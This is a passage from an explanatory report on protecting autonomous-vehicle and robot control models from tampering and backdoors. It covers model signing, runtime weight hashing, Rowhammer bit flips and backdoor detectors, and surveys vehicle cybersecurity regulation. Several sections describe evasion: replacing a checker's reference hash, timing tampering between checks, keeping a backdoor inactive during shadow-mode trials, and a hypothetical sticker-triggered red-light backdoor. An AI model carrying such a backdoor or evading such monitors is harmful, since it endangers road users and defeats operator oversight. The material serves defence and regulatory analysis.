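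The clearest documented link to vehicles and robots is NVIDIA, which supplies software for both. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed all its own models in the NGC catalogue since March 2025, and lists damage to equipment and harm to people among the risks of a compromised model. Signing protects developers who check the signature on a model they download. No published account appears to describe a vehicle or robot checking an OMS signature on board. Autonomous-driving companies may well use private systems for this, since they sign other software, but they rarely describe them.

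### When the approved file is the harmful one

A valid signature shows who approved a file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the file is safe. The software with the construction-zone fault was Waymo's own approved release, so a signature check would have passed it. A check would also pass weights with a backdoor planted before signing.

An attacker who controls the build system can get a malicious file signed without stealing a key. In 2020, investigators discovered that intruders had broken into the build system of SolarWinds, a US company that makes network-management software. The intruders inserted their code while the product was being built, the company signed the result, and as many as 18,000 customers received it. A customer who checked the signature would have found nothing wrong. Kuppusamy and colleagues cite a case that was easier to detect, in which a compromised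 download site distributed an altered copy of phpMyAdmin, a database tool. The change was made after the official release, so comparing the copy with the developer's signed hash would have revealed it.

Uptane's standard explicitly excludes compromised build systems and malware inside a trusted package from its scope. It suggests combining Uptane with in-toto, a system in which whoever carries out each production step signs a record of what went in and what came out. With these records, an inspector could notice if the weights leaving the test stage differed from those that reached the signing stage, but would still have to trust whoever signed each record. The Uptane community has also approved an add-on called Scudo for supply-chain security, though the standard describes it only as a possible future recommendation.

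Independent rebuilding removes some of the need to trust a single build system. Two teams with separate computers build the product from the same source code. If their files have the same hash, an intruder could have tampered with the build only by compromising both systems in the same way. This requires a reproducible build, which gives exactly the same file every time. Programmers achieve it by removing incidental differences such as the build date. A driving company could do the same for its driving program, and for the step that converts trained weights into the vehicle's format, as long as the conversion always rounds numbers in the same way.

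Training is much harder to repeat exactly. It usually starts from random weights and takes the examples in a random order, but a developer can record and reuse those random choices. Rounding is more of a problem. Take a computer that keeps only three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4:

- (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because the computer rounds 100.4 down to 100 each time.
- 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101, because it rounds 100.8 up.

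Training hardware splits sums among thousands of small processors, and the order in which they finish can vary from run to run. That order affects how the results are rounded, and the tiny differences can grow because each training step starts from the weights produced by the previous one. Two runs on the same data may therefore end with different weights and completely different hashes even if nobody interfered, so an inspector couldn't tell from a mismatch whether someone had.

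Developers can force the processors to add numbers in a fixed order, but this slows training and usually works only with identical hardware and software. A full repeat also needs about as much computing as the original run, and the second team would need the training data, which driving companies guard closely.

An option that takes less computing is to save the weights at intervals during training and have a second team repeat some of the stretches between saves. The team then compares its results with the saved weights, allowing for small rounding differences. Suppose the run has 1,000 stretches and the team repeats 50 chosen at random. If an intruder interfered with 100 stretches, the team has a better than 99 per cent chance of repeating at least one of them. If the intruder interfered with only one, the chance is 5 per cent. A small enough change might also pass as a rounding difference.

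Even an exact repeat of the training run would not expose poisoned training data. Both teams would train on the same examples and get the same weights, including the backdoor, and the matching hashes would make the model look more trustworthy than it is.

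## Checking the model before and during use

An operator needs to know whether each vehicle is running the approved model and whether that model drives safely. Comparing hashes can settle the first question but not the second. *TERMon* (2026), a paper on runtime monitors, explains that weight checks flag any change they detect, even one that has no effect on behaviour, and miss misleading input because it leaves the weights unchanged.

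### Hashing the weights while the vehicle drives

Secure boot and a check at loading verify the weights only before the vehicle starts driving. A program can detect later changes by recalculating the hash of the weights at intervals and comparing it with a stored reference.

*Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a test of periodic model checks on the QCar, a small robotic vehicle with an NVIDIA Jetson computer. The computer hashed its object-detection model and settings every 1, 3 or 5 seconds. The researchers tampered with them five times under each condition, and the check detected every change. In one timed case, detecting the change took 0.030 seconds and restoring the trusted version took another 0.002 seconds. The vehicle switched to a backup perception model instead of making an emergency stop. In another run, it stopped correctly at a stop sign 10 seconds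 after the tampering.

The perfect detection rate is unsurprising, because almost any change to a file changes its hash. The 0.030-second delay is probably not typical. If the tampering happens at a random moment, the average wait for the next check is half the interval, or 0.5 to 2.5 seconds. At the longest interval, a full-size car travelling at 15 metres per second could cover 75 metres before the check ran. The researchers also warn that hashing everything this often may be impractical in a vehicle with dozens of programs, and suggest checking only the safety-critical files.

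Large models take longer to hash. Gan and Ghodsi (2025) report in *Sentry* that an ordinary processor needs up to 26 seconds for a language model with 1.6 billion weights. Their system hashes the model on the graphics processor as the model loads, and was up to 269 times faster in tests. If the full speed-up applied to the 26-second case, the check would take about a tenth of a second, but repeating it on the road would still take computing time away from driving.

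Smaller checksums can run continuously alongside the network. *RADAR* (2021) reports that its checksums added less than 1 per cent to the network's running time in simulation. *HASHTAG* (2021) reports a higher figure for RADAR, 1.83 per cent on one image classifier, with 96.2 per cent of attacks detected. HASHTAG's own method stores a secret 8-bit hash for selected layers, and the paper reports 100 per cent detection when enough layers are covered. *BitShield*, a more recent defence by Chen, Yuan and colleagues, protects networks compiled into standalone programs. In tests, it added about 2 per cent overhead and cut the success rate of attacks on the weights from 96.24 to 7.48 per cent.

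The hash must also cover the network's graph, which is the list of operations and their order. Suppose someone changes the plus sign between the two terms in the two-input steering network to a minus. With the vehicle half a metre right of centre and pointing 2 degrees to the right, the output changes from −3 to −1, although both weights are unchanged. *ShadowLogic* (2025) describes backdoors that work by changing the graph, and recommends hashing all of it.

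### Memory that corrects its own errors

Error-correcting memory stores extra bits that let the hardware repair small errors. The simplest version keeps three copies of a bit and takes a majority vote. If the correct value is 0 and one flip changes 000 to 010, the vote still gives 0, but a second flip that changes it to 110 makes the vote wrongly give 1.

Practical error-correcting codes need fewer extra bits, but they too can correct only a limited number of errors in each group. An attacker who knows the grouping can aim several flips at one group, whereas accidental errors tend to be more spread out. *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* (2025) suggests saving memory by protecting only the sign bits that would do the most damage if flipped.

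*SANAI* (Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues, 2026) uses a secret key to scatter neighbouring weights among different groups. Flipping 500 chosen bits in an image classifier with ten categories reduced its accuracy to 10.1 per cent, no better than guessing, and correction restored it to 94.9 per cent. The researchers also designed a hardware checker that detects any single flipped bit as the weights load, without delaying the network. It adds 0.41 per cent to the chip's area and 0.63 per cent to its dynamic power. The area and power figures come from a synthesised chip design, not a vehicle. The researchers also assume that errors do not reach the memory that holds the correction data.

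Ordinary error-correcting memory does not detect altered weights stored by a program that has permission to write, because the hardware calculates new correction bits for them.

### Protected execution and attestation

Some processors support protected execution, which runs a program in an isolated area that other software, including the operating system, cannot read or alter. This usually includes encrypting the memory, but encryption alone does not stop tampering. *Tessera* (2026), a design for streaming encrypted weights to an AI chip, acknowledges this limitation of encryption.

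A four-bit example shows why. The encryption flips each bit of the weight wherever the secret key has a 1:

- The weight 5 is 0101 in binary. With the key 0011, the encrypted version is 0110.
- An attacker who does not know the key flips the first encrypted bit, which gives 1110.
- The chip decrypts this to 1101, which stands for −3 in the usual format for signed numbers.

The attacker has reversed the weight's sign without being able to read the weight. Tessera proposes countering this with a tree of hashes, in which each hash covers the ones below it and a secure part of the chip holds the top one. The chip could then check a small block of weights without hashing the whole model.

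Attestation lets the operator check a vehicle's software from a distance. It typically works like this:

1. During start-up, the vehicle's hardware records a hash of each program before it runs.
2. The operator's server sends the vehicle a random number.
3. The hardware signs the number and the recorded hashes with a key that never leaves the chip.
4. The server checks the signature and compares the hashes with the approved list.

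The random number stops an attacker from replaying a report that the vehicle made before the attack. If the hashes are wrong, the operator can keep the vehicle in its depot. But the report covers only what the hardware measured at the time, so it will not show altered weights if the start-up process does not hash them, or a bit that flips an hour later.

*Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) proposes combining repeated hashing on the accelerator with protected execution and attestation. This would close much of the gap, but the design relies on Intel's TDX, a server technology, so a vehicle would need an equivalent.

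### A checker on the compromised computer

On the QCar, the same computer ran the model and calculated the hashes. An attacker with root access could leave the check running but replace the reference hash, or give the check a clean copy of the weights while the vehicle drove on altered ones. Either way, the operator would see a normal result. *Compiled Models, Built-In Exploits* (2023) raises a similar problem with compiled networks, where the defence is part of the same program and can become a target. Gan and Ghodsi's system also assumes that the machine doing the check is secure.

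Even a checker that the attacker cannot alter may miss a temporary change to the model's weights. If the check runs every 5 seconds and the weights are wrong for 3 seconds at a random time, the check has a 60 per cent chance of detecting the change. An attacker who knows the schedule can fit the change between two checks. Running the check at unpredictable times makes this harder.

*BridgeHammer* (2026) covers Rowhammer attacks on memory shared by a processor and its built-in graphics chip. It tests a check with a longer gap, which hashes the weights once, just before the model goes into use, and blocks the model from running if the hash is wrong. This detects corruption already in memory, but not a bit flip that occurs afterwards.

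A stronger design would put the check on a separate processor that can read the driving computer's memory directly. That processor would keep the reference hash in storage that the driving computer cannot write to, and would send any alarm straight to the safety controller. The attacker would then have to compromise both computers, or an update service that supplies software to both.

### Testing how the approved model behaves

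None of these checks would find a backdoor in the approved weights. To find one, the developer has to study the model's behaviour, and each method of doing this can miss some kinds of trigger.

| Method | What the developer does | Triggers it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario tests | Runs the model through chosen situations in simulation or on a track | Any object, phrase or combination that the scenarios leave out |
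| Comparison with the previous version | Gives both models the same recordings and examines the differences | Triggers that are not in the recordings, and backdoors that both versions contain |
| Backdoor scan | Looks for signs of hidden behaviour in the model's weights, outputs or internal signals | Triggers of a kind that the scan was not designed for, or that work only in an untested part of the model |
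| Running without control | Gives the new model live sensor data while the approved model drives | Triggers that do not appear during the trial, or whose effect builds up only when the model is steering |
| Release to a few vehicles | Lets the new model drive a small part of the fleet | Rare triggers, and those tied to another place or a later date |

Simulation makes it practical to test many objects, one at a time, as possible triggers for a backdoor. Suppose a developer tests 1,000 objects in 20 positions and 10 kinds of weather, with one minute of simulated driving for each combination. That is 200,000 minutes of driving, which 1,000 computers running in real time could finish in under three and a half hours. Testing every pair of objects this way would take the same computers more than two months, so a backdoor that needs two objects at once is much harder to find. Both tests would miss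 a trigger that is not among the 1,000 objects.

Engineers can compare a new model with the previous version without specifying the correct behaviour in advance. They only have to explain why the two behave differently. But updates are meant to change how the vehicle drives. If the new model chooses a noticeably different path in 1 per cent of a million recorded scenes, engineers have 10,000 differences to sort through, and a malicious change could look like a slightly flawed improvement.

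### How many samples a backdoor search needs

VillainNet hides a backdoor in only some of a SuperNet's subnetworks, and a defender has to test 66 subnetworks on average to find one with the backdoor. Oygenblik and colleagues based that figure on samples of 1,000 subnetworks from each of 12 versions of the attack.

If each sample has a 1 in 66 chance of exposing the backdoor, the chance that n samples find it is:

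chance of detection = 1 − (65/66)ⁿ

With 66 samples, this is about 63 per cent. Reaching 95 per cent takes about 197 samples, and 99 per cent takes about 302.

This calculation assumes that the developer picks subnetworks randomly and independently, and that the detector never misses an affected one. If the detector missed half of them, the developer would need about 394 samples for a 95 per cent chance of finding one. A detector that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of clean subnetworks would raise at least one false alarm in 86 per cent of searches through 197 clean samples.

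The average of 66 also covers a wide range. In the easiest case, 67 of the 1,000 subnetworks showed the backdoor, and in the hardest only 4 did. The same 197 samples would almost certainly reveal the backdoor in the easiest case but would have only about a 55 per cent chance in the hardest, where a 95 per cent chance would require about 748 samples.

The assumption about the detector is the hardest to meet, because the researchers had the attacker's trigger, which a developer would not have. If a scan cannot detect that kind of trigger, taking more samples will not help.

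### Detecting a backdoor as it activates

Another approach is to monitor the model while it runs and raise an alarm when its internal signals look unusual. *TMT* (2026) tests such a detector on vision-language-action models. The detector learns what normal signals look like from attempts without a trigger, then checks the signals entering the network and how they change from one layer to the next.

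The researchers trained the detector on three simulated robot tasks and tested it on others, using three known backdoors.

| Backdoor | Effect on the robot | Triggered attempts detected | Normal attempts wrongly flagged | Average delay, in model decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadVLA | Fails its task | 100% | 0.57% | 0 |
| GoBA | Pursues the attacker's goal | 83.43% | 8.57% | 0.28 |
| DropVLA | Opens its gripper | 73.6% | 0% | 5.68 |

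The other detectors in the comparison did much worse against GoBA and DropVLA on these unfamiliar tasks. STRIP detected only 4 per cent of the GoBA attempts. TrustVLA detected every BadVLA attempt but only 18 per cent of the GoBA ones, and it wrongly flagged about half of the normal attempts. The researchers suggest that GoBA is hard to detect because each movement can look normal by itself. A driving backdoor that took a passenger to the wrong address might be hard to detect for the same reason.

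The detector also worked on a real robot arm, detecting every GoBA attempt on two new tasks with no false alarms. But an older method called RND did just as well, so the test may have been easy.

The results on new tasks also depend on having observed the backdoor before, because the detector uses a confirmed incident on a familiar task to choose which layers to monitor. Without this step, detection of DropVLA on new tasks fell to 15.2 per cent. For a driving company, that first incident might cause harm.

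If 8.57 per cent of Waymo's 400,000 weekly rides produced a false alarm, there would be about 34,000 a week. Robot tasks and taxi rides are too different for this to be a forecast, but a detector that stops the vehicle would need a far lower false alarm rate. The 100 per cent result for BadVLA is encouraging, though none of these tests involved a driving model.

### Proving a property of a steering network

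Formal verification uses mathematics to establish that a network's output stays within limits for every input in a defined set. Take the two-input steering network again, with an offset anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6 metres and a heading anywhere from 1 to 3 degrees:

- −4 × offset is between −2.4 and −1.6
- −0.5 × heading is between −1.5 and −0.5
- steering is therefore between −3.9 and −2.1

The vehicle steers left at every position in that range, including untested ones. In a larger network, the same method calculates the ranges layer by layer. It has to approximate the non-linear functions between layers, which makes the final range wider than the true one but never narrower.

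*Testing Between the Test Cases* (Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher, 2026) applied this to four camera-based steering networks in the CARLA simulator. The networks had between 5,152 and 101,888 neurons, small units that each calculate one sum. The networks controlled only the steering, and the car drove at a constant 20 mph.

The researchers tried to prove that fog, night and low sun would each change the network's steering by less than about 0.84 degrees on average along the route, compared with its steering in clear weather. A steady error of that size would use up the car's 67 centimetres of spare room in the lane in 1.85 seconds. The proof had to hold for every strength of each condition, even if the strength varied from place to place.

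On the highway route, the results matched every test drive, but this evidence is weakened because the researchers had used highway drives to choose the 1.85-second figure. They report that the results did not depend on the figure's exact value.

On the other route, a city road, a network trained only in clear weather stayed within the limit in the calculation for full-strength fog but exceeded it at 41 per cent of full strength. A developer who checked only the full-strength image would have missed this.

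The method also did not certify the largest network in fog or at night, even though the network had stayed in its lane in both conditions. The worst case required the fog or darkness to vary from place to place in a way that the simulator does not produce. A failed proof therefore does not always mean that a model drives badly.

*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) derives safety conditions for driving straight along a highway, then verifies a neural controller against them. The resulting safety guarantees have no time limit. A monitor can also use these conditions to restrict an unverified network while it drives, much like a safety controller.

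Neither approach rules out a backdoor in a full driving model. Ghalan and colleagues' proof covers images between clear weather and each of the three conditions, so it does not cover a trigger such as a sticker on a lamp post. A developer could try to prove that no pattern within a small patch of the image causes a dangerous output, but the proof would have to cover every place the patch could appear and would not apply to larger triggers. Ghalan and colleagues also kept their networks small because larger networks require more computation to verify.

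### Trials on the road

Before a new model takes control, the developer can run it in shadow mode. The new model receives live sensor data and plans a trajectory, but the approved model keeps driving. Engineers can compare the two on real roads without exposing passengers to the new model's mistakes, if the vehicle's computer has enough capacity to run both.

Shadow mode cannot show how the new model's errors would build up, because the model's commands do not move the vehicle. The controller backdoor in BADControl, for example, depends on a series of corrections that grow as the vehicle responds to them, and in shadow mode the vehicle would not respond. The developer should also make sure no input reveals whether the model is in control, because an attacker could use such an input to keep a backdoor inactive during the trial.

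The next step is to let the new model drive a few vehicles. A small trial limits how many people a harmful model can affect, but it finds rare triggers slowly. Suppose a trigger appears by chance on one ride in 100,000, and the developer releases the model to 1 per cent of a fleet that provides 400,000 rides a week. The trial covers 4,000 rides a week, so it has about a 4 per cent chance of encountering the trigger in the first week. Reaching a 95 per cent chance would take about 75 weeks. With 10 per cent of the fleet, it would take seven or eight weeks.

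Developers that update their models every few weeks are unlikely to wait that long. An attacker who controls the trigger can also wait to use it until the whole fleet has the new model, so a staged release mainly protects against ordinary faults and triggers that appear by chance.

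## What vehicle rules and standards require

Tests can miss a planted backdoor, and the more thorough ones are expensive, so it matters whether the law requires anyone to look for one. In much of the world, carmakers must meet cybersecurity rules before they can sell a vehicle. The United States has no equivalent federal standard, but it bars some driving software because of who made it. Regulators wrote most of these rules for conventional software, so applying them to a model's weights takes some interpretation.

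| Rule or standard | Binding? | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 155, on cybersecurity | Yes, in countries that apply it | In force |
| UN Regulation 156, on software updates | Yes, in countries that apply it | In force |
| UN Regulation 185, on automated driving | It will be, in countries that apply it | Countries can object until 30 January 2027 |
| UN Global Technical Regulation 26, on automated driving | Only once a country puts it into its own law | Countries voted for it in June 2026 |
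| ISO/SAE 21434, ISO 24089 and ISO/PAS 8800 | No, unless a law or contract requires them | Published in 2021, 2023 and 2024 |
| US connected-vehicle rule | Yes | The software ban starts with model year 2027 |
| China's GB 44495 and GB 44496 | Yes | In force for new vehicle types since January 2026 |

### The carmaker's duty to manage security

Many countries require type approval, official permission to sell a vehicle design. The UN Economic Commission for Europe's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) makes cybersecurity a condition of that approval. It covers cars, vans, lorries, buses, trailers and motorcycles that have at least one electronic control unit, or onboard computer. According to *UN R155 compliance*, by the security company VicOne, the regulation has applied to all new vehicles in the EU since 7 July 2024 and to new vehicle types in Great Britain since 1 June 2026.

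The approval authority first audits the manufacturer's cybersecurity management system, meaning the processes the company uses to find risks, test its vehicles and respond to attacks. A certificate for this system lasts up to three years, and the authority can withdraw it sooner. The authority then examines the vehicle type, for which the manufacturer must carry out an "exhaustive" risk assessment. It checks the documents and tests a sample of the security measures on a vehicle, concentrating on the highest risks.

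Only vehicle manufacturers can obtain this approval, as the UK's approval authority explains in *Cyber Security and Software Updating*. A company that supplies only the control model therefore has no approval to lose. The manufacturer must identify the risks its suppliers create and pass security requirements on to them, usually in contracts.

An annex to Regulation 155 lists threats that every manufacturer must consider. Several could give an attacker a route to the model's weights: dishonest staff with server access, a stolen signing key, a forged update, and parts or software designed to enable an attack. The list does not mention training data or neural networks. Its section on servers covers those "related to vehicles in the field", which clearly includes an update server but may not include the computers that train the model. A manufacturer must also consider any other relevant risk,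 so a careful one would include training anyway.

Regulation 155 also does not define how to manage the risks created by fleet operators, who are the manufacturer's customers, not its suppliers. *UN R155* (2026), from GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks UN vehicle rules, summarises a British paper on this gap. An intruder in an operator's control room could send unauthorised requests to its vehicles, so the paper proposes that manufacturers tell operators which minimum security controls they need.

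### Whether new weights count as a software change

UN Regulation No 156 covers vehicles that can receive software updates. It applies to updates made by cable in a workshop as well as over the air (itemis, *UNECE R156*). It entered into force on 22 January 2021, according to the text published by the EU (UNECE, *UN Regulation No 156*, 2021).

Regulation 156 does not mention weights, but it defines software as the digital data and instructions in an electronic control system. Weights are digital data, so replacing the weights file changes the software even if the program code stays the same. The definition of a software update also includes changes to configuration parameters, so a developer could not easily avoid the rule by describing the weights as settings.

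For each update, the manufacturer has to keep a record. Zastrow (2021), of the carmaker Stellantis, lists its main contents:

- the purpose of the update
- the systems or functions it may affect
- whether it affects any requirement for the vehicle's type approval
- how and under what conditions the vehicle can install it
- confirmation that the manufacturer has adequately verified and validated it

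The third item determines how much outside scrutiny new weights receive. If the update affects the type approval, the manufacturer must return to the authority, which may extend the approval or require more tests. If not, the manufacturer can install the update without asking. The manufacturer makes this judgement first, each time it retrains the control model, and the authority can examine the records later. A backdoor hidden from the manufacturer would not affect the judgement.

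Under the regulation, the software relevant to a particular approval has an identification number called an RXSWIN. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* describes a paper on a revised version of the regulation, under which an update to a registered vehicle generally requires an RXSWIN for every approval the manufacturer assesses. An RXSWIN alone cannot identify the weights, because two files can share one if the difference between them does not affect the approval. But the manufacturer must also keep a register of the software versions each RXSWIN covers, with their integrity validation data. This data includes checksums and hashes, according to the definition reproduced in Glama's *UN R156*. An investigator could therefore compare the hash of a vehicle's weights with the register if the manufacturer listed the weights file separately, or compare the hash of a larger package if the manufacturer hashed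 the weights as part of one.

Manufacturers must protect updates against tampering, but Regulation 156 does not tell them to use Uptane or any particular form of model signing.

### What the ISO standards add

The regulations specify what a manufacturer must achieve but leave most of the engineering method open. Standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) fill in much of that method. They are voluntary, but a carmaker can require a supplier to follow one by writing it into a contract.

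ISO/SAE 21434 covers cybersecurity engineering from a vehicle's design to the end of its life. VicOne describes it as the standard companies widely use to meet Regulation 155. The regulation mentions it only in a footnote, as an example of what an authority's assessors should know. ISO 24089 is a similar standard for software updates and complements Regulation 156. It covers the organisation that prepares an update, the systems that send it and the vehicle that installs it.

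ISO/PAS 8800, which covers the safety of AI in road vehicles, is the most relevant of the three to the model itself. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which ISO publishes before there is enough agreement for a full standard. To follow it, developers must manage their training data, define what the AI has to do safely and build an argument, with evidence, that it does so. ISO/PAS 8800 mainly addresses unintended errors, such as a dataset with too few cyclists at night. The same data checks might expose poisoned examples, but a developer looking for gaps may miss examples that an attacker has made to look ordinary.

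A carmaker would need all three to cover a weights file throughout its life, and could still miss a backdoor. A supplier's ISO/SAE 21434 certificate is evidence about the supplier's processes, but only indirect evidence about the model it delivers.

### The UN regulation on automated driving

On 24 June 2026, members of the UN's vehicle forum voted for two texts on driverless vehicles with the same technical content. UN Regulation 185, the binding version, belongs to a 1958 agreement whose members recognise one another's approvals. News reports that month said the UN had adopted the first global rules for driverless vehicles, which was slightly early for this regulation. Global Technical Regulation 26 belongs to a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, China and Canada, and Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes it as a non-binding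 template for national laws.

Regulation 185 still has to pass a six-month objection period. The United Nations (2026) notified the members on 30 July, so the period ends on 30 January 2027. The regulation will then be adopted and become law unless more than a fifth of the members object. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports 62 members, so a rejection would take 13 objections. That is unlikely, because more than half the members voted in June, all in favour.

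The regulation covers Level 3 and above. A manufacturer must show that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, according to Inside Global Tech. It does this mainly through an audited safety management system and a safety case, which is a structured argument backed by evidence. Testing still takes place in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, but GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) reports that the rules rely less on pass-or-fail tests than on the safety case and monitoring of vehicles in service. This suits a control model that changes every few weeks. It also means that an assessor who does not know what to ask about training data could approve a weak safety case.

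The regulation's security requirements largely build on Regulations 155 and 156. Its fallback requirements distinguish between systems that need a person ready to take over and those that do not. *The UN GTR for ADS*, from AUTOCRYPT, another vehicle-security company, explains that if nobody takes over, the vehicle must bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition", the regulation's version of the minimal risk condition. Because the regulation sets outcomes rather than prescribing technology, it seems to let the manufacturer decide whether the fallback runs on a separate computer. An assessor thinking about a broken sensor might therefore accept a fallback that depends on the altered control model.

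A manufacturer must report certain cases in which a vehicle needed to reach this condition but failed to. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises SAE's criticism that a vehicle stopped in an unsafe place has still reached the condition, so the manufacturer need not report the stop under this requirement.

Governments are already discussing how to improve the regulation. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists three papers from October 2026 that bear on control models:

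- Japan proposed considering requirements specific to end-to-end systems, because investigators may find it hard to reproduce such a system's decisions or trace the cause of an accident.
- The Netherlands proposed an AI management system that would cover data, model development and changes to the model. Authorities would audit the developer's processes and would not have to approve every model update again.
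- The UK and its approval authority considered approving a driving system separately from the vehicle, as authorities already do with tyres and lights.

Under the Dutch proposal, the rules would clearly cover training. They would also rely even more on process audits, which are poor at detecting a single malicious change by someone who otherwise follows the procedures.

### The American rule on Chinese and Russian software

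In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles instead of seeking type approval, and Regulations 155 and 156 do not apply. According to Inside Global Tech, no federal safety rule specifically for automated driving was in force as of May 2026. NHTSA (2026) asked for public comments on the draft global regulation, partly to consider how it might relate to future American rules. It is also collecting comments for new voluntary guidance from July 2026 to July 2027.

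The Commerce Department's connected-vehicle rule, published in January 2025, is binding but addresses a different issue, the software's links to China or Russia. It bars companies from importing or selling connected passenger vehicles that contain certain software if the company that designed, developed, manufactured or supplied that software is owned by, controlled by or subject to the jurisdiction or direction of either country.

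The ban covers software that runs the vehicle's outside connections, such as its cellular modem, and software that runs automated driving at Level 3 and above. The second category would include a robotaxi's control model but not a Level 2 system like FSD (Supervised). The definition does not mention weights, but it does include software that directly enables the automated driving function, and a driving program cannot perform that function without its weights.

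The software ban starts with model year 2027. Carmakers often begin selling a model year in the second half of the previous calendar year, so the rule was already affecting new cars in late 2026. A separate ban on connection hardware starts with model year 2030. From model year 2027, manufacturers with a sufficient link to China or Russia also cannot sell new connected vehicles with the covered systems in the United States, even if they build the vehicles there and another company writes the software.

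There are several limits:

- The rule leaves out vehicles above 10,000 pounds, or about 4.5 tonnes, so it does not cover city buses or heavy driverless trucks. Commerce said in 2025 that it planned a separate rule for them.
- It exempts some older software, provided that no company with a sufficient link to China or Russia has maintained or changed it after 17 March 2026.
- It generally exempts open-source software, unless a company has modified it for its own product and not shared the result.
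- It does not ban sensors such as lidar merely because a Chinese company made them.

The second exemption is of little use for a control model that a Chinese developer keeps retraining, because the exemption would end with the first set of new weights.

### Ownership as a test of trust

One argument for judging a supplier by its ownership is that inspection can miss a backdoor. If a developer cannot reliably find one in its own model, an American importer is unlikely to find one in somebody else's. The supplier may also keep a remote connection to the vehicle, as Yutong did with the bus that Ruter tested, so the model could be changed after it passes inspection. A government can order a company within its jurisdiction to cooperate and keep the order secret. Ownership is also comparatively easy to check before a sale, whereas an attack may leave no evidence until it happens.

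The objection is that a supplier's ownership does not show whether its model file is safe. A Chinese supplier's model may be harmless, and an intruder or employee may have planted a backdoor in an American supplier's model. Customers of SolarWinds, an American company, installed malicious code that the company had signed. Carmakers must declare that they comply with the rule, but the rule concerns where the software came from and does not require them to test how the model behaves. It also removes suppliers from the market without any finding that their products are unsafe.

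Both arguments are sound, but they concern different attackers. The ownership test reduces the risk that a foreign government will attack through a supplier it can command. It does little against criminals, dishonest employees, poisoned public datasets or a break-in at an approved supplier. It would be a serious mistake for a carmaker to treat compliance with the Commerce rule as proof that its control model is safe.

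### China's mandatory standards

China regulates the vehicle more directly, through two mandatory national ("GB") standards, GB 44495-2024 on vehicle cybersecurity and GB 44496-2024 on software updates. Both have applied to new vehicle types since 1 January 2026 and will apply to already approved types from 1 January 2028.

The two Chinese standards resemble UN Regulations 155 and 156 in requiring management systems for cybersecurity and software updates. The main difference is that the Chinese cybersecurity standard contains more specific technical requirements for the vehicle, with test methods for checking them. For instance, a laboratory can test whether a vehicle rejects an altered update. Results from these tests are easier to compare between manufacturers than risk assessments that each manufacturer writes for itself, but a fixed list of tests becomes outdated.

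China is also writing its own rule for automated driving. Its representative told a UN working group in January 2026 that the rule builds on the draft global regulation with additional and more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

A Chinese company selling in Europe has to satisfy both Chinese and European rules. Neither the Chinese standards nor Regulation 155 restricts suppliers by nationality, so a control model could meet both and still be illegal to sell in an American car.

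### Delivery robots and drones

A delivery robot that travels on the pavement does not fit the vehicle categories in Regulation 155. The automated-driving regulation does not cover it either, because that regulation applies to cars, buses, vans, lorries and certain light four-wheeled vehicles. UN expert groups concluded by June 2026 that delivery robots and urban shuttles might need a category in future, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026).

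In the EU, general product laws cover part of this gap. The Machinery Regulation, which is due to apply from 20 January 2027, requires manufacturers to protect safety-related software and data from corruption. The Cyber Resilience Act covers most products that contain software and can connect to a network or another device. Since 11 September 2026, it has required manufacturers to give an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product. Its main security requirements apply from December 2027. The Act exempts vehicles that fall under the EU's vehicle safety law, so the maker of a pavement robot may face a stricter reporting deadline than Regulation 155 sets for the maker of a robotaxi.

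Drones come under aviation law. The EU divides civil drone flights into three categories by risk. Low-risk flights need no individual permission, operators of riskier flights must usually assess the danger and obtain an authorisation, and the most dangerous flights require certified aircraft. The Cyber Resilience Act covers ordinary drones but exempts those with an aviation certificate. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration regulates civil drones, while states and cities mostly decide where delivery robots may travel. None of these civil rules apply to military drones.

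Vehicle rules also have little effect on private owners. Regulation 155 places duties on manufacturers and authorities, so it does not punish an owner who installs different model weights in their own car. National rules on roadworthiness or insurance might, but an inspector would need a way to detect the change.

### A signed model with a backdoor

Suppose a supplier trains a control model for a carmaker in the EU. One of the supplier's employees plants a backdoor that makes the car ignore a red light when a certain sticker is in view. The supplier signs the model file with its genuine key, the carmaker finds nothing wrong in testing, and 5,000 driverless cars install it.

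The update rules would probably not expose the backdoor, because the signature is valid and the hash matches the register. The carmaker can also truthfully record that the update was meant to improve driving at junctions and passed the tests.

The supplier duty in Regulation 155 is the strongest legal reason to look for the backdoor. The regulation's annex describes almost this exact attack, in which someone manipulates the software before the update "although the update process is intact". The remedy it lists is secure update procedures, but these would still deliver the backdoor to all 5,000 cars. For software engineered to enable an attack, the annex lists only following good cybersecurity practice.

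A more useful provision of the regulation requires the manufacturer to put another appropriate remedy in place if a listed one is not sufficient. On a strict reading, the manufacturer should ask for records of the training data, limit what any one employee can change, or pay for an independent search for backdoors. The regulation does not list these measures, however, and an authority might accept a contract in which the supplier promises to follow ISO/SAE 21434. The duty may expose the backdoor before anyone is hurt, depending on how demanding the authority is and whether the search happens to include the right kind of trigger.

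Separate approval for driving systems could help, because an authority would audit the supplier directly. According to a British paper on the idea, as reported by GlobalAutoRegs, responsibilities would be hard to divide and companies might withhold information from each other. A supplier could decline to show the carmaker its training data, arguing that the authority had already seen it.

The first sign of an attack would more likely be a car running a red light. Regulation 155 requires manufacturers to monitor their vehicles for attacks and to provide data for investigating them. These requirements help only if someone suspects an attack and the data include the camera images that show the sticker.

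Once the carmaker knows about the problem, it must report it. Regulation 155 requires the carmaker to report on its monitoring at least once a year, or more often "if relevant", which leaves it unclear how quickly it must act. The EU's general type-approval law is clearer. It requires a manufacturer to inform the authorities immediately if its vehicle presents a serious risk. The supplier's duty to tell the carmaker would come mainly from their contract, so a carmaker should insist on a deadline in hours.

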